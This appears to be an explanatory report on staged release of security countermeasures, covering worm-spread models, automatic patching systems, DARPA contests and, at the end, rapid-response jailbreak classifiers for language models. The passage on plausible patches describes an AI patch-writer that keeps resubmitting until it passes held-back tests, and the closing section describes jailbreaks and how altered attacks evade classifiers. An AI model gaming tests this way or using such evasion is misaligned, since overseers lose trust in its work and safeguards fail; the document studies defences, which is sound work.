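In the examples so far, every machine had a fixed risk. A worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to another, becomes more dangerous as it spreads. While infections are few, their number doubles at regular intervals, so each hour of delay allows more new infections than the one before.

Suppose a worm has infected 100 of the vendor's machines when the release begins and would double every two hours if no machine had the rule. After 12 hours it would have infected 6,400. A worm that picks its targets at random wastes attempts on protected machines, so at 10% coverage it grows 10% more slowly. Over the 12 hours of the staged release, it grows as much as it would in 11.17 hours with no machines protected, and infects about 4,800 machines. That is a quarter fewer, although no more than a tenth of the machines had the rule, because the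 slower spread also spares some of the machines still waiting for it.

The first hour of this staged release allows about 40 additional infections. Delaying full coverage from hour 12 to hour 13 would add about 1,760. Opening the release to everyone at hour 4 would limit the total to about 400.

The result also depends heavily on the worm's speed. If infections doubled every hour instead of every two, the worm would infect about 180,000 machines by hour 12. An immediate release would lose 20,000 machines on average, and the schedule would lose the same number if the doubling time were roughly an hour and a half. In an emergency, engineers may not be able to measure the doubling time accurately enough to know which option would lose fewer machines.

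Partial coverage can stop a worm if owners clean or disconnect infected machines, but it can only slow the worm if those machines go on spreading it indefinitely. If each infected machine in an uncovered fleet would infect R others before its owner cleaned or disconnected it, the outbreak shrinks once coverage exceeds 1 − 1/R, which is 50% for R = 2 and 90% for R = 10. A stage covering 10% of the fleet would stop only an outbreak that was barely growing, with R below about 1.1.

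On 25 January 2003 the Slammer worm began to spread through Microsoft's database software, too fast for any staged response to keep up. It doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, according to *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003), by Moore, Paxson and colleagues. It infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, and at least 75,000 machines in total. Code Red, a 2001 worm, took 37 minutes to double because it had to wait for a reply from each machine it contacted. Slammer fitted into a single small packet and needed no reply, so it could spread as fast as a machine's internet connection allowed. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), by the same researchers, describes the outbreak in more detail.

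Many sites began filtering the Slammer worm's traffic within an hour. This relieved the overloaded networks, but Moore and colleagues found that it did nothing to limit the spread, because Slammer had already infected almost every machine it could. The filters were unusually safe because few important internet services needed the port (a numbered channel for network traffic) that the worm used. Moore and colleagues warn that if Slammer had used the port for web traffic or for looking up internet addresses, blocking that port could have done more harm than the worm.

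Slammer is weak evidence against staging. Microsoft had released a patch about six months earlier, before the flaw became public, which left time for a careful release lasting weeks. The losses came from machines that still lacked the patch when the worm arrived. On the morning of the outbreak, a one-hour canary stage would have been useless, but so would an immediate release that took an hour to reach everyone.

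Faster worms are possible in principle. Granneman's *The math behind Flash Worms* quotes a 2004 paper by Staniford, Moore and colleagues, who simulated a version of Slammer with a list of every vulnerable machine prepared in advance. The simulated worm reached 95% of a million machines in 510 milliseconds. Such a worm does not search at random, so patching some machines would do much less to slow its spread to the others.

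### Which machines should go first

The vendor's schedule specifies how many machines receive the rule at each stage but not which ones. The same formula shows how much the order in which machines receive it matters when some face more attacks than others.

Suppose 100,000 of the million machines face the internet directly and attackers compromise 0.91% of them per hour, compared with 0.01% of the other 900,000, which sit behind other defences. The average rate is still 0.1%, and if the vendor fills the stages at random, the protection lost is still about 11,000 machines. The loss falls to about 4,400 if the exposed machines fill the first three stages and rises to about 11,900 if they go last.

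US federal policy already takes exposure into account. HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive Improving How Federal Agencies Prioritize the Reduction of Cyber Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists four criteria in CISA's June directive: the exposure of the affected system, whether attackers are known to be exploiting the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much technical control the attack gives them.

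However, organisations often prefer to start with their least critical systems, which are seldom the exposed ones. Suppose an outage on an exposed machine does ten times as much damage as an outage elsewhere. With the same 2% chance of a fault, starting with the exposed machines adds expected damage equal to 180 ordinary outages if the fault appears in the first stage, and 1,800 if it appears in the second. Both figures are well below the roughly 7,500 compromises that this order prevents. If the fault appears only in the third stage, the added damage is 18,000, and starting with the least critical machines is better.

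The vendor can get most of both benefits by trying the rule on 1,000 unimportant machines for an hour, then covering the exposed machines in the second stage and a slightly enlarged third stage. By the same formula, this order results in only about 35 more compromises than starting with the exposed machines. However, the canary machines may not be representative of the exposed servers.

### The best day to apply a patch

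Once a vendor releases a countermeasure, its customers often decide when to install it. *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime* (Beattie, Arnold and colleagues, 2002) modelled that choice for administrators who cannot test every patch themselves but can wait while other people install it and discover its faults.

In their model, p_fail(t) is the chance that a patch which still seems safe on day t will turn out to be faulty. It falls as other users gain experience. The chance of a break-in without the patch, p_breach(t), rises as attack tools spread. The administrator should install the patch on the first day when

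p_fail(t) × cost of a bad patch + cost of installing ≤ p_breach(t) × cost of a break-in

If installation costs almost nothing and a break-in costs C times as much as a bad patch, this becomes p_fail(t) ≤ C × p_breach(t). They expect recovery from a break-in to be harder in most cases, but note that C can be less than one, as with a patch that corrupts files for a year before anybody notices.

To estimate p_fail, Beattie and colleagues examined 136 entries from a public catalogue of vulnerabilities, dated 1999 to 2001. Vendors had issued patches for 112 of them and later revised or withdrew 20, or about 18%. Half of those 20 problems were found within 17.5 days, but the slowest took 500 days. Three of the replacement patches were faulty too. The curve of resolved problems bends at about 10 and 30 days, so the researchers suggested installing patches at one of those times.

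These dates use only half of the model, because Beattie and colleagues had no general estimate of p_breach and left each site to work out its own. They cite an experiment with deliberately vulnerable machines in which an old, unpatched system could survive as little as a few days. Even the ten-day wait would probably be too long for such a machine. The sample is also small and more than twenty years old.

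They say that the best day to install the patch is the one on which the two risk curves cross, because the total risk is then lowest. This is not generally true if p_breach(t) is the chance of a break-in by day t. Suppose the chance of an undiscovered fault starts at 18% and halves every 17.5 days, while the chance of a break-in rises by 0.8 percentage points a day. With equal costs, the curves cross after about 13 days, when the combined risk is about 21%, compared with 18% for installing the patch immediately. The administrator should wait another day only if that reduces the risk of a bad patch by more than it raises the risk of a break-in, which is also the test for a single stage.

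Beattie and colleagues mention in a footnote that their advice would work much less well if everyone followed it. If all administrators wait ten days, nobody finds the faults before then. A staged release solves this problem by installing the patch on some machines first. Later models treat timing in broader economic terms. Ioannidis, Pym and Williams, for example, model the arrival of patches as shocks to the confidentiality and availability of a large organisation's systems, and derive patching strategies from this.

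### A budget for total harm

A vendor may prefer to set a limit on the damage it will risk and then release as quickly as that limit allows. Li, Mao and Bojinov (2023), in *Balancing Risk and Reward*, developed an algorithm for this. The vendor chooses a budget B for total harm and a tolerance δ, the highest acceptable chance of exhausting the budget. The algorithm then calculates how many users should receive the new version at each stage.

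The algorithm first divides the tolerance among the stages. For ten stages and an overall tolerance of 5%, an equal division allows each stage about a 0.5% chance of using up the remaining budget. After each stage, the algorithm compares users with and without the new version, updates its estimate of the average effect and calculates the remaining budget. It then solves a quadratic equation for the largest next group that keeps the risk within that stage's allowance. If even a small group would be too risky, the release stops. The release is designed to reach half of the users, where the comparison between the two groups is most precise, so full coverage is a separate decision.

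The security vendor could use the same principle to choose the size of its first stage. If it will accept at most a 1% chance of losing more than 1,000 machines, and the rule has a 2% chance of disabling every machine it reaches, the first stage can include at most 1,000 machines.

Li and colleagues tested the algorithm on several kinds of simulated release, running each kind 5,000 times with a tolerance of 5%. When the new version's effect stayed the same from stage to stage, the release exhausted its budget about 1.2% of the time, even when the data did not follow the bell curve that the basic model assumes. The algorithm failed to control the risk when the effect grew steadily worse, because it based each group's size on the milder harm in earlier stages. A delayed harm could cause the same error.

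They also reconstructed a six-stage release at LinkedIn, using simulated users because the individual records were private. LinkedIn's staff had chosen the schedule without a formal budget, but their schedule roughly matched one the algorithm produced when it reserved much of the budget for later stages. This suggests the method gives plausible schedules for ordinary features.

For a countermeasure, the model's main omission is the harm that occurs while users wait. The budget counts the effect on users who receive the new version, but not the harm to everyone else. If attacks became ten times more frequent during the release, the limit would stay the same unless somebody raised it. The model also assumes that one user's version does not affect another user's outcome. This is untrue of a worm, because protecting one machine helps to protect its neighbours.

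### Learning a release schedule by trial and error

Pritchard, Nagaraju and Fiondella (2022), in *Automating Staged Rollout with Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether a program could learn when to widen a release. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions and gradually favours those that earn higher rewards. In this study, the program could keep the software with 50 internal testers, release it to 1,000 users, or release it to all 10,000. After each failure, the software returned to the testers for repair.

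The reward combines low downtime and early delivery. In the model, a failure during the 1,000-user stage causes a tenth of the downtime of a failure at full release. But faults appear at a rate proportional to the number of users, so the rate is 20 times as high in the 1,000-user stage as in testing, and 200 times as high at full release. A cautious schedule therefore reduces the damage from each fault, but finding all the faults takes longer.

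The evaluation compared the learning program with fixed schedules chosen in hindsight, using an old record of 136 software defects found during about 25 hours of testing. The program's schedules had about 2.8 times as much downtime on average for the same delivery time, and took about 2.7 times as long for the same downtime. The program came close to the best fixed schedules only when it accepted a lot of downtime.

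The comparison is a hard test for the program because the fixed schedules had the benefit of the complete data. But the program had 136 failures to learn from, and a vendor in an emergency hopes to have none. Pritchard and colleagues also left attackers out of the model, so a late delivery only deprives users of new features. A vendor could include the protection lost in the reward, but the program would need a reliable attack rate, which is hard to estimate in the first hours of an attack.

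### Why staggered groups still wait

Security teams often report their patching speed as a single average. A company that installs fixes continuously can have the same 30-day average as one that saves them for fixed dates. In *Mean Time to Remediate Is Not a Fielding Model*, Omelchenko (2026) calculated how much difference the schedule makes when attackers also change their methods.

In his model, defenders choose improvements in response to attackers' techniques, and attackers change their techniques in response to the defences actually in place. Delays can make this cycle unstable, so that each side's adjustments grow instead of dying away. He calculates a patching process's capacity, which he defines as the strongest attacker pressure it can withstand before this happens. His comparison holds the average delay at 30 days and adds 15 days for work such as testing and approval.

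| How fixes reach machines | Capacity | Loss compared with continuous patching |
|---|---|---|
| Continuously | 2.767 | None |
| Every 15 days | 2.732 | 1.3% |
| Every 30 days | 2.623 | 5.2% |
| Every 30 days, in two to eight staggered groups | 2.628 | 5.0% |
| Every 60 days | 2.286 | 17.4% |

The schedules have the same average because the 60-day release installs every waiting fix, while the 30-day release installs two thirds of them and defers the rest.

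Staggered groups barely reduce the loss. Some group receives fixes every week or so, but each machine still waits for its own monthly date. When a process was already close to its limit, staggering made it stable in one example and unstable in another. A company therefore can't assume that staged groups give it the benefits of continuous patching.

The 17.4% is a loss of capacity in the model and does not mean 17.4% more break-ins. Omelchenko used invented scores for the attackers' pressure and modelled routine releases rather than emergency ones. The general pattern held when he varied the attackers' speed of adjustment over a sixteenfold range, and the loss from 60-day releases never fell below about 12%. The modelled attackers adapt to the defences they meet but do not plan around the release calendar or try to manipulate the emergency bypass.

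### Attackers who react to the release

A real attacker may see the countermeasure being introduced and change plans, but only Omelchenko's model lets attackers adapt. Beattie and colleagues assume that the risk of a break-in rises regardless of what the administrator does, and the other two models have no attacker.

An attacker who controls a few canary machines could react by interfering with the trial, crashing those machines to trigger the health gate. If the vendor then halted the release after the first stage for a six-hour investigation, the fleet would spend another 6 million machine-hours unprotected. At an attack rate of 0.1% per hour, attackers would compromise about 6,000 more machines because of the false alarm.

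Attackers may also learn from the countermeasure. Suppose they are compromising 0.05% of uncovered machines per hour when the release begins. The vendor expects to lose about 5,600 machines if it stages the release and 20,000 if it releases to everyone immediately, so it chooses staging. An hour later, somebody works out the flaw from a copy of the rule, and the attack rate rises tenfold. If the vendor keeps to its schedule, it will lose about 50,000 machines.

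The vendor does not have to keep to the schedule. At the new rate of 0.5% per hour, the eight-hour stage would be justified only if it had at least a 4% chance of revealing a fleet-wide fault. The vendor put that chance at 2% before the trial began, and several hours without a fault should have lowered it. The vendor should release the rule to everyone by hour 4 at the latest.

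## Experiments with automatic patching, sandbox testing and staged release

The models of protection lost count time from when the countermeasure is ready, but writing it can take much longer than any canary stage. *Automatically Patching Errors in Deployed Software* (Perkins, Kim and colleagues, 2009) cites an average of 28 days for maintainers to develop and distribute a fix for a security flaw. Several research groups have tried to shorten this by having a program write the defence during the attack. The program then has seconds or minutes to test whether the defence is safe.

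### Vigilante and the alert that anyone can check

*Vigilante* (Costa, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2005) describes a system that contains worms without human help. Its detectors are computers that run specially instrumented copies of network services. A machine that does not need a database can still run one in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the real one, to detect attacks. The detector tracks data that arrives from the network and reacts when the service is about to run that data as a program or use it to choose the next instruction.

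The detector then broadcasts an alert containing the messages that caused the takeover. The receiving machine can test the alert by replaying those messages, so it doesn't have to trust the sender. It replaces the worm's instructions with a call to a harmless function and sends the messages to a copy of its own service running in a sandbox. If the harmless function runs, an attacker could have run any code the same way. The machine then destroys the copy and prepares a clean one. A fake alert fails this test, so it never leads to a filter.

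After a successful check, the machine suspends the real service and replays the attack. It records every condition on the message that led the program towards the takeover, and uses those conditions as the filter. For Slammer, the broader version of the filter checks that the first byte is 4 and that the following bytes are not zero, up to the position where the worm overwrites an address in memory.

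Costa and colleagues tested the system on Slammer, Code Red and Blaster, a worm that attacked a Windows service. In the full test, an alert travelled from a detector through three intermediate machines to a vulnerable one, and each machine checked it on the way.

| Step | Slammer | Blaster | Code Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector writes the alert | 0.018 s | 0.206 s | 2.7 s |
| One machine checks it | 0.010 s | 0.018 s | 0.075 s |
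| Whole chain, from attack to last check | 0.079 s | 0.305 s | 3.0 s |
| Vulnerable machine writes the filter | 0.024 s | 0.273 s | 3.4 s |

The system stopped all three worms, and installing a finished filter took less than a millisecond. A defence this fast could have helped even during the Slammer outbreak.

The chain had only five machines on a local network, and the evidence for larger networks comes from simulation. In a simulated population of 500,000 machines, worms infected less than 5% of the vulnerable machines when one in a thousand of those was a detector. This held when infected machines flooded the network with fake alerts. Once a worm hit a detector, the alert reached almost all machines in about 2.5 seconds. The defence weakened when each check took one second, when the worm spread eight times as fast as Slammer, or when 10,000 machines were infected at the start.

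In the laboratory, the filters and the interception of network traffic used at most about 2% of the processor's time, even with ten attacks arriving per second. Costa and colleagues claim that the narrower version of each filter never blocks a harmless message. They reason that any message that matches it could exploit the flaw if it arrived while the service was in the same state as when the machine wrote the filter. However, a service in a different state might handle the same message safely. The broader filter can match harmless messages, so the system passes its matches to the narrower filter and then, if necessary, to a slow but thorough analysis.

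The sandbox check shows that a machine, with its own settings, is vulnerable to the attack. Because each machine tests a copy of itself, there is much less reason to doubt the result than if a vendor had used a tidy replica. But the check tests the alert, not the filter, and no ordinary traffic passes through the filter before the machine installs it. The performance tests did send ordinary traffic, but the database requests in the Slammer test used a different channel from the worm, so they barely tested the filter. Only use on many real networks could show whether some customers' unusual but legitimate messages match the filter's conditions.

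Attackers could also look for gaps in the filters. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that a variant of Blaster might escape the filter by placing a key string elsewhere in the message, and that splitting an attack across packets would evade the filters they had built. Replaying the original worm in the sandbox would not reveal either weakness.

### Patches tested against a site's own requirements

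Vigilante (2005) leaves the vulnerable program unchanged. *Countering Network Worms Through Automatic Patch Generation* (Sidiroglou and Keromytis, 2005) describes a system that rewrites the program and tests the new version before it replaces the old one.

The experiments concentrate on buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data into a reserved area of memory than it can hold. Sensors send suspicious requests to an instrumented copy of the server in a sandbox. If a request causes an overflow, the instrumentation identifies the buffer and the function involved. A second tool then edits the source code to move the buffer to another part of memory, between two protected blocks. When an attack overruns the buffer, it hits a protected block, and the program jumps past the function that caused the overflow. Another approach is to switch off the vulnerable feature if hardly anyone uses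 it.

The sandbox runs each candidate version against the original attack and a set of tests that the site's administrator wrote in advance, such as making a purchase. A version that passes both replaces the running server.

Sidiroglou and Keromytis tried the relocation method on 17 programs with known overflows and fixed 14, or 82%. With so few programs, the true success rate could be anywhere from 57% to 96%, even if the 17 were a random sample of vulnerable software. They measured speed separately, on the Apache web server. Editing and recompiling took under three seconds, and they estimated that the whole cycle from detection to an updated server could take under ten seconds.

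The evidence on side effects is thinner. They report that the patches contained the attacks without doing harm, but the functional tests they describe are modest. One was a script that fetched a file from a small server they had written, and another covered Apache's basic functions without its additional modules. Even if none of the 14 successful patches did any harm, the 95% upper bound on the share of harmful patches is 19%. The method can also do harm because, after the jump, the program continues without whatever the skipped function would have produced. In most of the programs they examined, the code did not use the function's return value, which makes the jump safer there than it would be in general.

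Sidiroglou and Keromytis say that they cannot guarantee safety. They suggest that an administrator who values safety over speed could approve each patch by hand or run a larger set of tests lasting tens of minutes. A firewall could block all traffic to the service in the meantime. This keeps the worm out, but customers lose the service for as long as the tests run. Every false alarm that reached the testing stage would cause the same outage.

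### How ClearView repairs a running program

ClearView, built by Perkins and colleagues, changes running programs without restarting them or needing their source code. It chooses between repairs by monitoring what happens after it applies them.

The system first observes the program in normal use and records properties that always hold, called invariants, such as a certain number never being negative or a certain instruction only ever calling one of four functions. Meanwhile, monitors check for two signs of attack: writing outside a reserved block of memory and jumping to an illegal address. When a monitor detects either one, it shuts the program down, which stops the attack but also leaves the user without the program.

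ClearView next installs small patches that only check the invariants near the point of failure, to find out which ones the attack breaks. After two more attacks, it looks for invariants that were always true in normal use and false just before each failure. For each of these it writes one or more candidate repairs, which act only when the invariant is broken. A repair may force a value back into its normal range, skip a function call, or return early from the function.

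For example, one attack made the Firefox browser calculate a negative length for a piece of text. The copying routine treated the negative number as a very large positive one and wrote the attacker's data across memory. ClearView had learned that this length was always at least one. Its repair set the length to one whenever the calculated value was lower, and Firefox kept running.

ClearView gives each candidate repair a score equal to its successes minus its failures, plus a bonus if it has never failed. It counts a repair as successful once the program has run with it for ten seconds without a failure or crash. If the program fails later, the repair's score drops and ClearView may switch to another candidate.

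The system runs across what Perkins and colleagues call an application community, a group of machines running the same program. The machines share the work of learning and can try different repairs in parallel. Once an attack on a few members has produced a working repair, the rest receive it without having been attacked. At any moment, however, the central server applies the best-ranked repair to every machine, with no canary group to test it first. The repair is therefore everywhere before anyone knows much about it, and safety depends on quick rollback and on the repair doing nothing in normal use.

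The drawback of that second safeguard is that a repair that acts only when an invariant is broken behaves like a dormant defect if the invariant is wrong. Suppose the browser had never processed empty text during learning, and ClearView inferred that the length is always at least one. The repair would then alter the first legitimate page that contained empty text, perhaps weeks later, and ten seconds without a crash would not have revealed the problem.

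### The red-team exercise

DARPA, the US defence research agency, hired the company Sparta to attack ClearView. In February 2008, eleven Sparta engineers spent four days at MIT attacking a small community of machines running Firefox 1.0.0, an old version with many known flaws. Engineers from Mitre refereed. The attackers had months of access to ClearView's source code, its test results and its makers' analysis of its weaknesses.

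The attackers targeted ten flaws, each of which let them run their own code on an unprotected browser. ClearView blocked all ten attacks. It produced a working repair for seven of the flaws during the exercise and for two more after its makers changed the set-up. The table shows how many times the attackers had to repeat each attack before a repair worked, and how long ClearView took in total.

| Flaw | Attacks needed | Minutes | Result |
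|---|---|---|---|
| Negative text length | 4 | 7.9, on a slower computer | Repaired |
| Unchecked script objects (two attacks) | 4 and 5 | 2.4 and 3.4 | Repaired |
| Memory management (three attacks) | 4, 6 and 6 | 2.4, 3.4 and 3.4 | Repaired |
| Negative array index | 12 | 15.9 | Repaired |
| Overflow in memory blocks (two attacks) | 4 and 4 | 2.9 and 2.4 | Repaired only after the exercise |
| Wrong buffer size for some website names | None worked | 28.5 spent | Not repaired |

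The array attack took longest because programmers had apparently copied the same mistake into three places, and ClearView had to repair them one after another. Perkins and colleagues give an average of 4.9 minutes per repair across nine attacks, including the two that ClearView could not repair during the exercise.

In one of the three failures, ClearView was set to look for broken invariants in too small a part of the program. In another, the learning pages had not exercised the relevant code. Fixing the third would have required an invariant about the sum of several lengths, which ClearView could not express.

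The attackers also tried to make ClearView harm its users. They compared the repaired browser with the original on 57 legitimate web pages that they had chosen and ClearView's makers had not seen. They found no differences, even with all the successful repairs installed together. They could not get ClearView to install a repair when there was no attack. Neither mixing attacks on different flaws nor varying the attack on a single flaw disrupted it. Several candidate repairs crashed the browser or did other damage, but ClearView discarded them.

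This is stronger evidence than the earlier experiments offered, because the testers were independent and wanted the system to fail, but it does not rule out substantial harm. If the 57 pages had been a random sample of the web, the result would be compatible with visible faults on up to 5% of pages. Seven harmless sets of repairs would be compatible with a third of all such repairs being harmful. The sample was not random, because the attackers picked pages to cover a range of browser functions, which probably made the test harder than ordinary browsing.

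The conditions also favoured ClearView because its makers had trained it on twelve web pages that exercised features related to known Firefox flaws, and had limited learning to those parts of the program. The twelve pages loaded in 5.2 seconds without learning and in about 1,600 seconds with it. A community defending itself against unknown flaws would have to learn about the whole program, dividing the work among its machines. In the configuration used for the exercise, pages also took three times as long to load as in an unprotected browser, or one and a half times as long with only the basic monitor. Users would face that delay every day, whether or not anyone attacked.

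The rules excluded machines that send false reports. In a real community, an attacker who controlled a few members could send such reports and provoke a bad repair, much as an attacker on a canary machine could trigger a health gate. Perkins and colleagues suggest reproducing the failure and trying the repair on trusted machines before distributing it, which would add the canary stage that the system lacks. The delay would do less harm than with an ordinary patch, because the monitors already stop the attack by closing the program. Users cannot use the browser while they wait for a repair, but the attacker does not get in.

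Perkins and colleagues compared ClearView's repairs with those written by Firefox's developers. The developers often checked for the error and abandoned the whole operation, and in one case they removed an image feature. ClearView tended to correct the value and let the program continue, so that the malicious image displayed normally. Continuing works well in a browser, where a slightly wrong page does little harm. In a program that calculates doses or payments, a crash might be better than a plausible wrong number. Perkins and colleagues also consider the approach a poor fit for programs that require exact correctness.

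### Mirage and the choice of representatives

ClearView is designed for a community of near-identical machines. *Staged Deployment in Mirage, an Integrated Software Upgrade Testing and Distribution System* (Crameri, Knežević and colleagues, 2007) addresses the opposite case, in which a patch may work at the vendor but fail on customers' machines because they are different.

A survey of 50 system administrators found that security was their most important reason for installing upgrades, yet 70% said they held back from installing some. Half had a separate test environment, but only four had one configured identically to their real machines. Of the 50, 48% had encountered problems that their initial tests missed. The respondents were volunteers from professional mailing lists and a forum, so the percentages may not apply to administrators in general. Still, the shortage of identical test environments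 helps explain why a clean sandbox trial so often fails to show that an upgrade is safe.

Mirage groups machines by the files, libraries and settings an application depends on. Software on each machine records these and reduces them to short fingerprints. The machine compares its fingerprints with those of the vendor's reference machine and reports the differences. Machines with the same differences go into the same group. If the vendor has supplied no tool for interpreting a type of file, Mirage compares raw chunks of the file instead and groups machines whose total number of differences is small.

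Each group has one or more representatives that receive an upgrade before the others. A representative first runs the upgrade in a virtual machine built from its own files. Mirage replays inputs it previously recorded for each affected application and compares the new outputs with the recorded ones. It discards network messages that the upgraded program tries to send. If an output differs, the machine's user decides whether the difference is acceptable.

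This test suits many security patches, which should leave the handling of legitimate inputs unchanged. But it covers only inputs that the machine recorded, and it does not measure speed. It also cannot cover the drivers that connect the operating system to hardware. This is a serious gap, because several administrators in the survey had installed faulty drivers that stopped machines from starting.

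The groups help most when a fault affects few machines. A random canary group may miss the security vendor's 2,000 machines with the old operating system, but representatives from every group will always include one. The vendor also knows which group failed and can release the rule to the rest. If engineers need 24 hours to repair the rule and attackers compromise 0.1% of uncovered machines per hour, they would compromise about 24,000 machines if the vendor halted the whole release, but about 48 if it held back only the old ones.

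That benefit depends on the quality of the grouping. If machines in a group behave differently, a rule that works on the representative may crash the others, or a rule that would have protected them may be rejected because it fails on the representative. Crameri and colleagues tested their grouping method on real upgrade problems from the survey and found it effective, especially when the vendor had stated which settings mattered. Their fingerprints covered files and settings but not hardware or network protocols, so machines in the same group could still differ in important ways.

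A vendor using Mirage has to choose the order in which groups of machines receive an upgrade. Crameri and colleagues measure harm by the number of machines that test a faulty upgrade, and delay by the time until each user gets a working one. Starting with the machines most like the vendor's own gets the upgrade to most users sooner, while starting with the least similar machines uncovers problems earlier. In their simulations, staging greatly reduced users' testing effort and still reached a large share of machines quickly, though it delayed some upgrades.

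In an emergency, testing all groups at the same time limits losses better than testing them in turn. Suppose the million machines form 50 equal groups and each representative needs an hour. If the vendor finishes one group before starting the next, the last group waits 50 hours and attackers compromise about 25,000 machines at the same 0.1% rate. If all 50 representatives test in the first hour, attackers compromise about 1,000. Testing in turn means that a fault common to every group harms one representative instead of 50, but this spares only 49 representatives.

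Mirage also lets a vendor skip the groups and send an upgrade to everyone when it is urgent and the vendor is highly confident in it. Such confidence may be misplaced, because the administrators surveyed ranked differences between environments among the common causes of failure, and a vendor cannot detect those on its own machines.

Keeping a detailed record of every machine's configuration is risky, because an attacker who stole it could look up which machines had a vulnerable file. Crameri and colleagues propose that each machine work out its own group and report only a scrambled code for it.

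### Contests in which patching had a price

DARPA later made the drawbacks of patching part of a competition. In the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge, in August 2016, seven computer systems competed without human help. Each had to find flaws in unfamiliar programs, protect its own copies and attack its opponents'.

In each round, a system's score for a program was its availability multiplied by its security and by a factor that rewarded successful attacks. Availability ranged from zero to one and fell if the program lost functions or ran too slowly. Security was two if no opponent broke in and one if any did. Installing a patch took the program out of service for a round, so even a perfect patch scored nothing in that round.

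These rules imply a break-even point like the one for staged releases. If opponents would break into the unpatched program in a fraction q of the remaining N rounds, its defensive score is (2 − q) × N. A perfect patch scores 2 × (N − 1), so it is worth installing only if it would prevent more than two successful break-ins (q × N > 2). A patch that permanently reduces the program's availability by a tenth must prevent break-ins in more than a fifth of the remaining rounds, however long the game lasts.

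The contest gave entrants a reason to make their systems test for slowness and lost functions, which the early worm defences had hardly measured. These side effects were also much clearer in the contest than they are in practice, because the organisers had written the programs themselves for a simplified operating system and could say exactly what each program ought to do. A security vendor has no such complete description of its customers' software.

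The AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA concluded in August 2025, allowed systems based on large language models. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source software. According to DARPA's published totals, the seven finalists together found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and produced patches for 11. A patch took 45 minutes on average.

These totals count the flaws that at least one of the seven systems could repair, and a single system would have repaired fewer. They do not include the share of submitted patches that were wrong, which a vendor needs to know when deciding whether to release an AI-written patch. The scoring penalised inaccurate submissions, so teams had a reason to hold back patches they doubted. In an emergency with no such penalty, the same systems might produce more patches, including more bad ones.

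### Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

Researchers in automatic repair call a patch plausible if it passes the available tests, and correct if it fixes the flaw without breaking anything else. A plausible patch may block only the one attack in the test suite, or it may stop that attack by removing a function that the tests never use.

The share of plausible patches that are wrong depends on how often the patch writer is right, as well as on the tests. Suppose an AI system writes a correct patch 60% of the time, and the tests pass every correct patch and 20% of the wrong ones. About 12% of the patches that pass are then wrong. If the system writes a correct patch only 20% of the time, for example on an unfamiliar kind of flaw, about 44% of the patches that pass the same tests are wrong.

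Generating many patches and keeping the first that passes can turn a fairly good test into a poor one. If a system can't write a correct patch for a flaw and offers ten wrong ones, each with an independent 20% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 89%. ClearView also searched this way, but its monitors kept checking every repair after the first ten seconds.

A patch that breaks a common function causes errors in the canary group, which can trigger a health gate, but a patch that fails to fix the flaw causes no errors. The vendor then sees coverage rise to 100% while attackers go on compromising 1,000 machines an hour. ClearView could detect such a failure because the attackers kept repeating the same attack on monitored machines. If nobody attacks the canary machines, the vendor has to run the attack itself, preferably in several variants that the patch's author has not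 seen.

Keeping some tests back also reduces the risk of accepting a wrong patch after repeated attempts. If a second set of tests, unknown to the system that writes the patches, independently passes 20% of wrong patches, the chance of accepting a wrong one after ten attempts falls from 89% to about 18%. The 57 pages in the ClearView exercise served this purpose, since the program had not been run on them and its makers had not seen them beforehand. The protection depends on keeping both the second set of tests and its results from the system. If the system receives the results and tries again, it can end up searching for patches that pass those tests too.

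## Trials of new safeguards and defensive agents for AI systems

An AI safeguard is often easier to release than a software patch, because it runs on the developer's servers and users don't have to install anything. The most common kind is a classifier, a program that scores each request or answer and blocks those that look dangerous. Developers use classifiers mainly against jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get a language model to give help it would normally refuse.

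### From a few examples to a working filter

Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests an hour, and its developer learns that people are using a new jailbreak. Engineers collect the few successful examples they have and have another language model write hundreds of variants. They train the classifier that screens requests on these variants and on harmless requests, or just adjust its threshold. Next they test it on attacks they held back and on stored traffic, which shows how many past requests it would have refused. If the results are acceptable, they run the classifier in shadow mode, where it flags live requests without blocking them, and then let it block. All this can take just a few hours, and the engineers can quickly undo the change by switching the classifier off. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) mentions a rapid-response programme that works around the clock on new jailbreaks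 of GPT-6 Astra.

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how few examples such a response needs. The researchers used six known jailbreak strategies against three language models of the time, each guarded by a classifier that screened incoming requests. They gave the defence one or a few successful examples of each strategy, plus about 1,000 machine-written variants. They then attacked again with the same strategies and with altered versions it had not been given.

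Retraining the classifier worked best. After one example of each strategy, it cut the success rate of the original attacks by 99.6% and of altered ones by 93.6%. Text-matching patterns written by a language model also worked well against the original attacks but lost much more of their effectiveness against altered ones. Writing more variants of each example greatly improved the defence, which suits an emergency because producing them takes only computing time.

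A persistent attacker can still succeed after a 93.6% reduction. If an altered attack worked half the time before the response, it works 3.2% of the time afterwards, and someone who makes 20 independent attempts has about a 48% chance of succeeding at least once. The researchers had also chosen their alterations in advance, whereas a real attacker can keep changing a request until it works. They also assumed that the developer can recognise successful jailbreaks after the event, but the response never starts if nobody notices one.

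Peng and colleagues' evidence on side effects is weaker. On WildChat, a public collection of requests to ChatGPT, their classifier refused only slightly more requests after retraining than before. But its training data included harmless requests from the same collection. Automatic filters had also removed inappropriate content from WildChat, probably including many of the borderline requests that a classifier is most likely to misjudge.

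### False refusals on real traffic

Anthropic tested its Constitutional Classifiers on traffic from users of its Claude models. The classifiers are trained on artificial examples based on a written set of rules. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that a version trained to block dangerous chemistry requests raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations. That is about 19 extra refusals, so the true increase could be roughly 0.2 to 0.6 points. The classifiers also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

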